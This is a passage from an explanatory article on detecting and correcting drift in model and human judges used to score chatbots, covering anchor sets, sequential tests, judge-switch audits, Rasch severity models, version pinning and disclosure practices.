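The stricter prompt was a better test of that, because a stricter judge makes the chatbot look worse. Li ran 120 streams with it, and in half of them the chatbot got worse too. With a waiting window of 300 replies, the method correctly attributed 110 runs to the judge and wrongly attributed the other 10 to the chatbot alone, while with a window of 50 it got 91 right. On a second dataset, of summaries, it made no mistakes with the longer window.

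A verdict of "judge" counted as correct even when both the judge and the chatbot had changed, since Li's rule isn't designed to detect both changes at once. An evaluator who gets this verdict still has to check the chatbot, using corrected scores or a judge that hasn't changed. The method was also worse at detecting a decline in the chatbot than a change in the judge. When only the chatbot changed, the method correctly attributed the change to the chatbot in 41 of 60 runs and missed the change in 17.

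Too few anchor scores can make the method fail. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 replies, the method had only 45 anchor scores after the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash, instead of 180, and it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li artificially made the judge much harsher, the sparse anchors detected the change too late, and the method wrongly attributed it to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

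A longer waiting window makes judging slightly more expensive, but its main drawback is the delay. If the chatbot talks to people in distress, it may be wise to go back to its previous version during the wait, even though the judge may turn out to be at fault.

### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

A more common way to watch a judge is a rolling z-test. After each new anchor score, the evaluator tests at the 5% level whether the average of the most recent scores differs from the starting average. In Li's simulation, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, the alarm came before the change.

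The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm. With *n* independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 monthly tests and 75% for 27. Li's streams had 240 anchor scores each, but successive windows share most of their data, so the tests were far from independent and the false alarm rate stayed below 100%.

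Betting avoids the problem and gives false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. An evaluator who prefers an ordinary test can fix the test dates in advance and divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them. With 12 monthly tests, each would require a *p*-value below about 0.4%. This is simpler, but a change early in the month goes unnoticed until the next test.

The judge changed some time before any test detected the drift, so the evaluator should look back through the dated anchor scores to find where they moved, and treat every ordinary score since then as suspect. A sudden jump probably comes from a new version or prompt, and the saved settings may show which.

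Anchors also have limits. Li's method pools all topics, so it may miss a change in how the judge scores just one, such as grief. And if users now expect something different from a chatbot, the old human labels may be out of date. In that case, people should relabel the anchors, and the judge should rescore them to set a new usual gap.

### Before switching to a new judge

An evaluator who knows that the judge will change can have both judges score the anchors before the switch. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, enough for each of two judges to score 48 anchors twice. The audit covers three questions in order.

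| Question | Sign of a problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell good from bad? | More than half of its scores are the same, or good and bad anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Does it rank the anchors as the old judge did? | The two judges agree less with each other than either agrees with its own repeat scores | Rescore the old material, or keep the old judge |
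| Has the offset moved? | The judges disagree about whether more than 10% of the anchors pass | Adjust the scores |

Here is a small invented case of each, with five anchors on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Anchor conversation | Old judge | Resolution lost | Order changed | Offset moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold and unhelpful | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Practical but cold | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Adequate | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
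| Kind but impractical | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Excellent | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Average | 3.36 | 4.04 | 3.36 | 3.06 |

The judge that has lost its resolution gives four of the five anchors the same score. Subtracting 0.68 would restore the old average, but the cold conversation would still score the same as the kind one. The evaluator should keep this judge out of use, or try a different prompt and repeat the audit.

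The judge that ranks the anchors differently has exactly the same average score as the old judge. Three of the ten pairs of anchors are reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If each judge's repeat scores have a tau of 0.8 with its first scores, the reversals are more than noise. No adjustment can undo them, so the new judge should rescore the old conversations. The old and new chatbots can then be compared, but only the human labels can show whether the new judge's ranking is better.

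In the last column, every score is 0.3 lower, so the evaluator can add 0.3 to the new judge's scores. This raises the company's successor chatbot from 4.0 to 4.3, correctly placing it 0.2 above the old chatbot's 4.1. Real shifts vary from anchor to anchor. If the changes on individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.5, an offset estimated from 48 anchors has a margin of error of about 0.14, which is most of the 0.2 improvement. Rescoring the March conversations would avoid this extra uncertainty.

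In Sunkavalli's data, an adjustment based on 100 anchor essays reduced the false 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet to almost nothing on average, and any one adjustment was usually accurate to within 13 points. But individual essays still got the wrong scores. With one harsh judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of essays failed when they should have passed. Adjusting the scores cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed.

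The audit needs more testing. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them to two new pairs of judges. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, they recommended adjusting the scores. Yet the two judges' rankings of the anchors had a tau of 0.85, below their repeat values of 0.89 and 0.92, so under a literal reading of the second question, the old material needed rescoring. On the larger pool, adjusting the scores reduced disagreement about which proposals passed from 33% to 19%, which is still a lot. When the transcripts exist and the judge is a cheap model, rescoring seems the safer default.

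For pairwise ratings, the equivalent is to have the new judge compare a sample of the old pairs again. Whatever the repair, the evaluator should keep the original results and store the corrected ones next to them, because the correction may be wrong.

### Human graders

Human graders need similar checks, but they may remember anchors, so it's better to draw the anchors from a large pool and mix them in with new conversations without marking them.

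School testing programs have monitored scorer consistency for decades. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, has a second scorer mark 5% of answers in its large state samples and 25% in its smaller national ones. It also gives current scorers answers from an earlier assessment. NAEP's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency* compares how often current scorers match the earlier scores with how often the earlier scorers matched each other. The match rate should fall by no more than 10 percentage points on questions worth four to six points, and by no more than 8 percentage points on questions worth two or three.

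As with model judges, high agreement can hide drift if most of the disagreements go in the same direction, so an evaluator should also test the average difference. NAEP does this with *t* statistics that its supervisors can calculate during scoring.

A grader who has drifted needs retraining, such as reviewing the anchors where their scores have moved. NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* describes a pool of 300 answers per question that supervisors use for retraining. Retraining fixes only future scores. *The Quest for Consistency*, from the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, also recommends rescoring the work of graders who did badly on answers with expert scores. For a grader who drifted, that means rescoring everything since their last good check.

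### Estimating severity and quality together

When many graders each score different conversations, a many-facet Rasch model can correct for their severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this form for scores from 1 to 5:

log(*P*(*c* + 1) / *P*(*c*)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ.

The left side is the log-odds that the grader gives a score of *c* + 1 instead of *c*. On the right, θ is the quality of the item, ρ is the grader's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is how hard it is to move from *c* to *c* + 1. The model estimates all four from the scores.

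Suppose a conversation has a quality of 1, and δ and τ are 0 for the step from 3 to 4. A lenient grader with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 for giving a 4 rather than a 3, which makes a 4 about 4.5 times as likely. For a harsh grader with a severity of 0.5, a 4 is only about 1.6 times as likely as a 3. If the harsh grader gives one conversation a 3 and the lenient grader gives another a 4, the difference in severity could explain the scores even if the conversations are equally good.

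This only works if the graders' work overlaps. If one grader scores only chatbot A and another scores only chatbot B, a two-point gap could come from the chatbots or the graders. Shared anchors solve this problem. They also let analysts measure drift by entering each grader's March and June scores as if they came from two people. Otherwise, the standard model assumes that each grader's severity stays constant, an assumption that the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) is designed to relax.

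Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the method to human labels of AI output. It works for model judges too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on the same severity scale as thousands of people who had rated social media comments for hate speech. They also found a problem that didn't show up in the agreement statistics. On a question about violence, the models agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the estimated steps of the answer scale were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean more of the quality being measured.

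A single severity number can't describe a change in taste, or a change like Gemma's, which went in opposite directions for weak and strong proposals.

### Pinned versions and retired ones

Pinning means requesting a dated version of a model, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. It prevents most unannounced changes of judge. Scores can still shift if the provider changes the software that runs the model, so pinned judges need anchors too. Running a downloaded model gives the evaluator more control, provided the software and settings also stay the same.

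Pinning doesn't help once the provider withdraws a version. Sunkavalli discovered that Claude Sonnet 4 had been withdrawn when the service refused every request in a routine check with 12 fixed essays. Sunkavalli kept the scores Sonnet 4 had already given and left the rest blank rather than substitute another model.

If the provider announces a retirement in advance, the evaluator should run the audit while both judges are available. If the old judge has already gone, the new judge can rescore the saved conversations, and the evaluator can compare the results with the old judge's saved anchor scores. If no one saved the scores or the conversations, the evaluator should start a new series and not connect the old scores to the new ones. NAEP reports no cross-year scoring consistency for its 2011 writing test because students took it on computers for the first time, so the results could not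 be placed on the earlier scale.

### What a published result should disclose

Sunkavalli hopes that reports of using a model judge will routinely add "and here is its severity, measured this week." A reader who has to rely on a score or rating needs somewhat more than that:

- the exact version and settings of each chatbot, the dates of the conversations, and whether the users were real people, simulated users or a script
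- how many versions or prompts the developer tried before choosing the one in the results
- who the judges were, including the version and temperature of a model judge, or the number and background of human graders and how the evaluator recruited them
- the full prompt or instructions, with the meaning of each end of the scale and the rule for ties
- how often the judge agreed with people on the same material, and how often those people agreed with each other
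- the size and make-up of the anchor set, the date of the last check, and how far the anchor scores had moved
- any change of judge, prompt or graders during the period, with the results before and after it shown separately
- any correction for severity, length or style, with the uncorrected results alongside
- for a score, how many conversations got each score, as well as the average
- for a rating, the opponents, the number of comparisons for each pair, whether the judge saw both orders, how the evaluator counted ties, and where the zero of the scale is
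- how the evaluator calculated the margin of error, and whether it allows for several verdicts on the same scenario or from the same judge
- where to find the transcripts and raw verdicts, or why they aren't public
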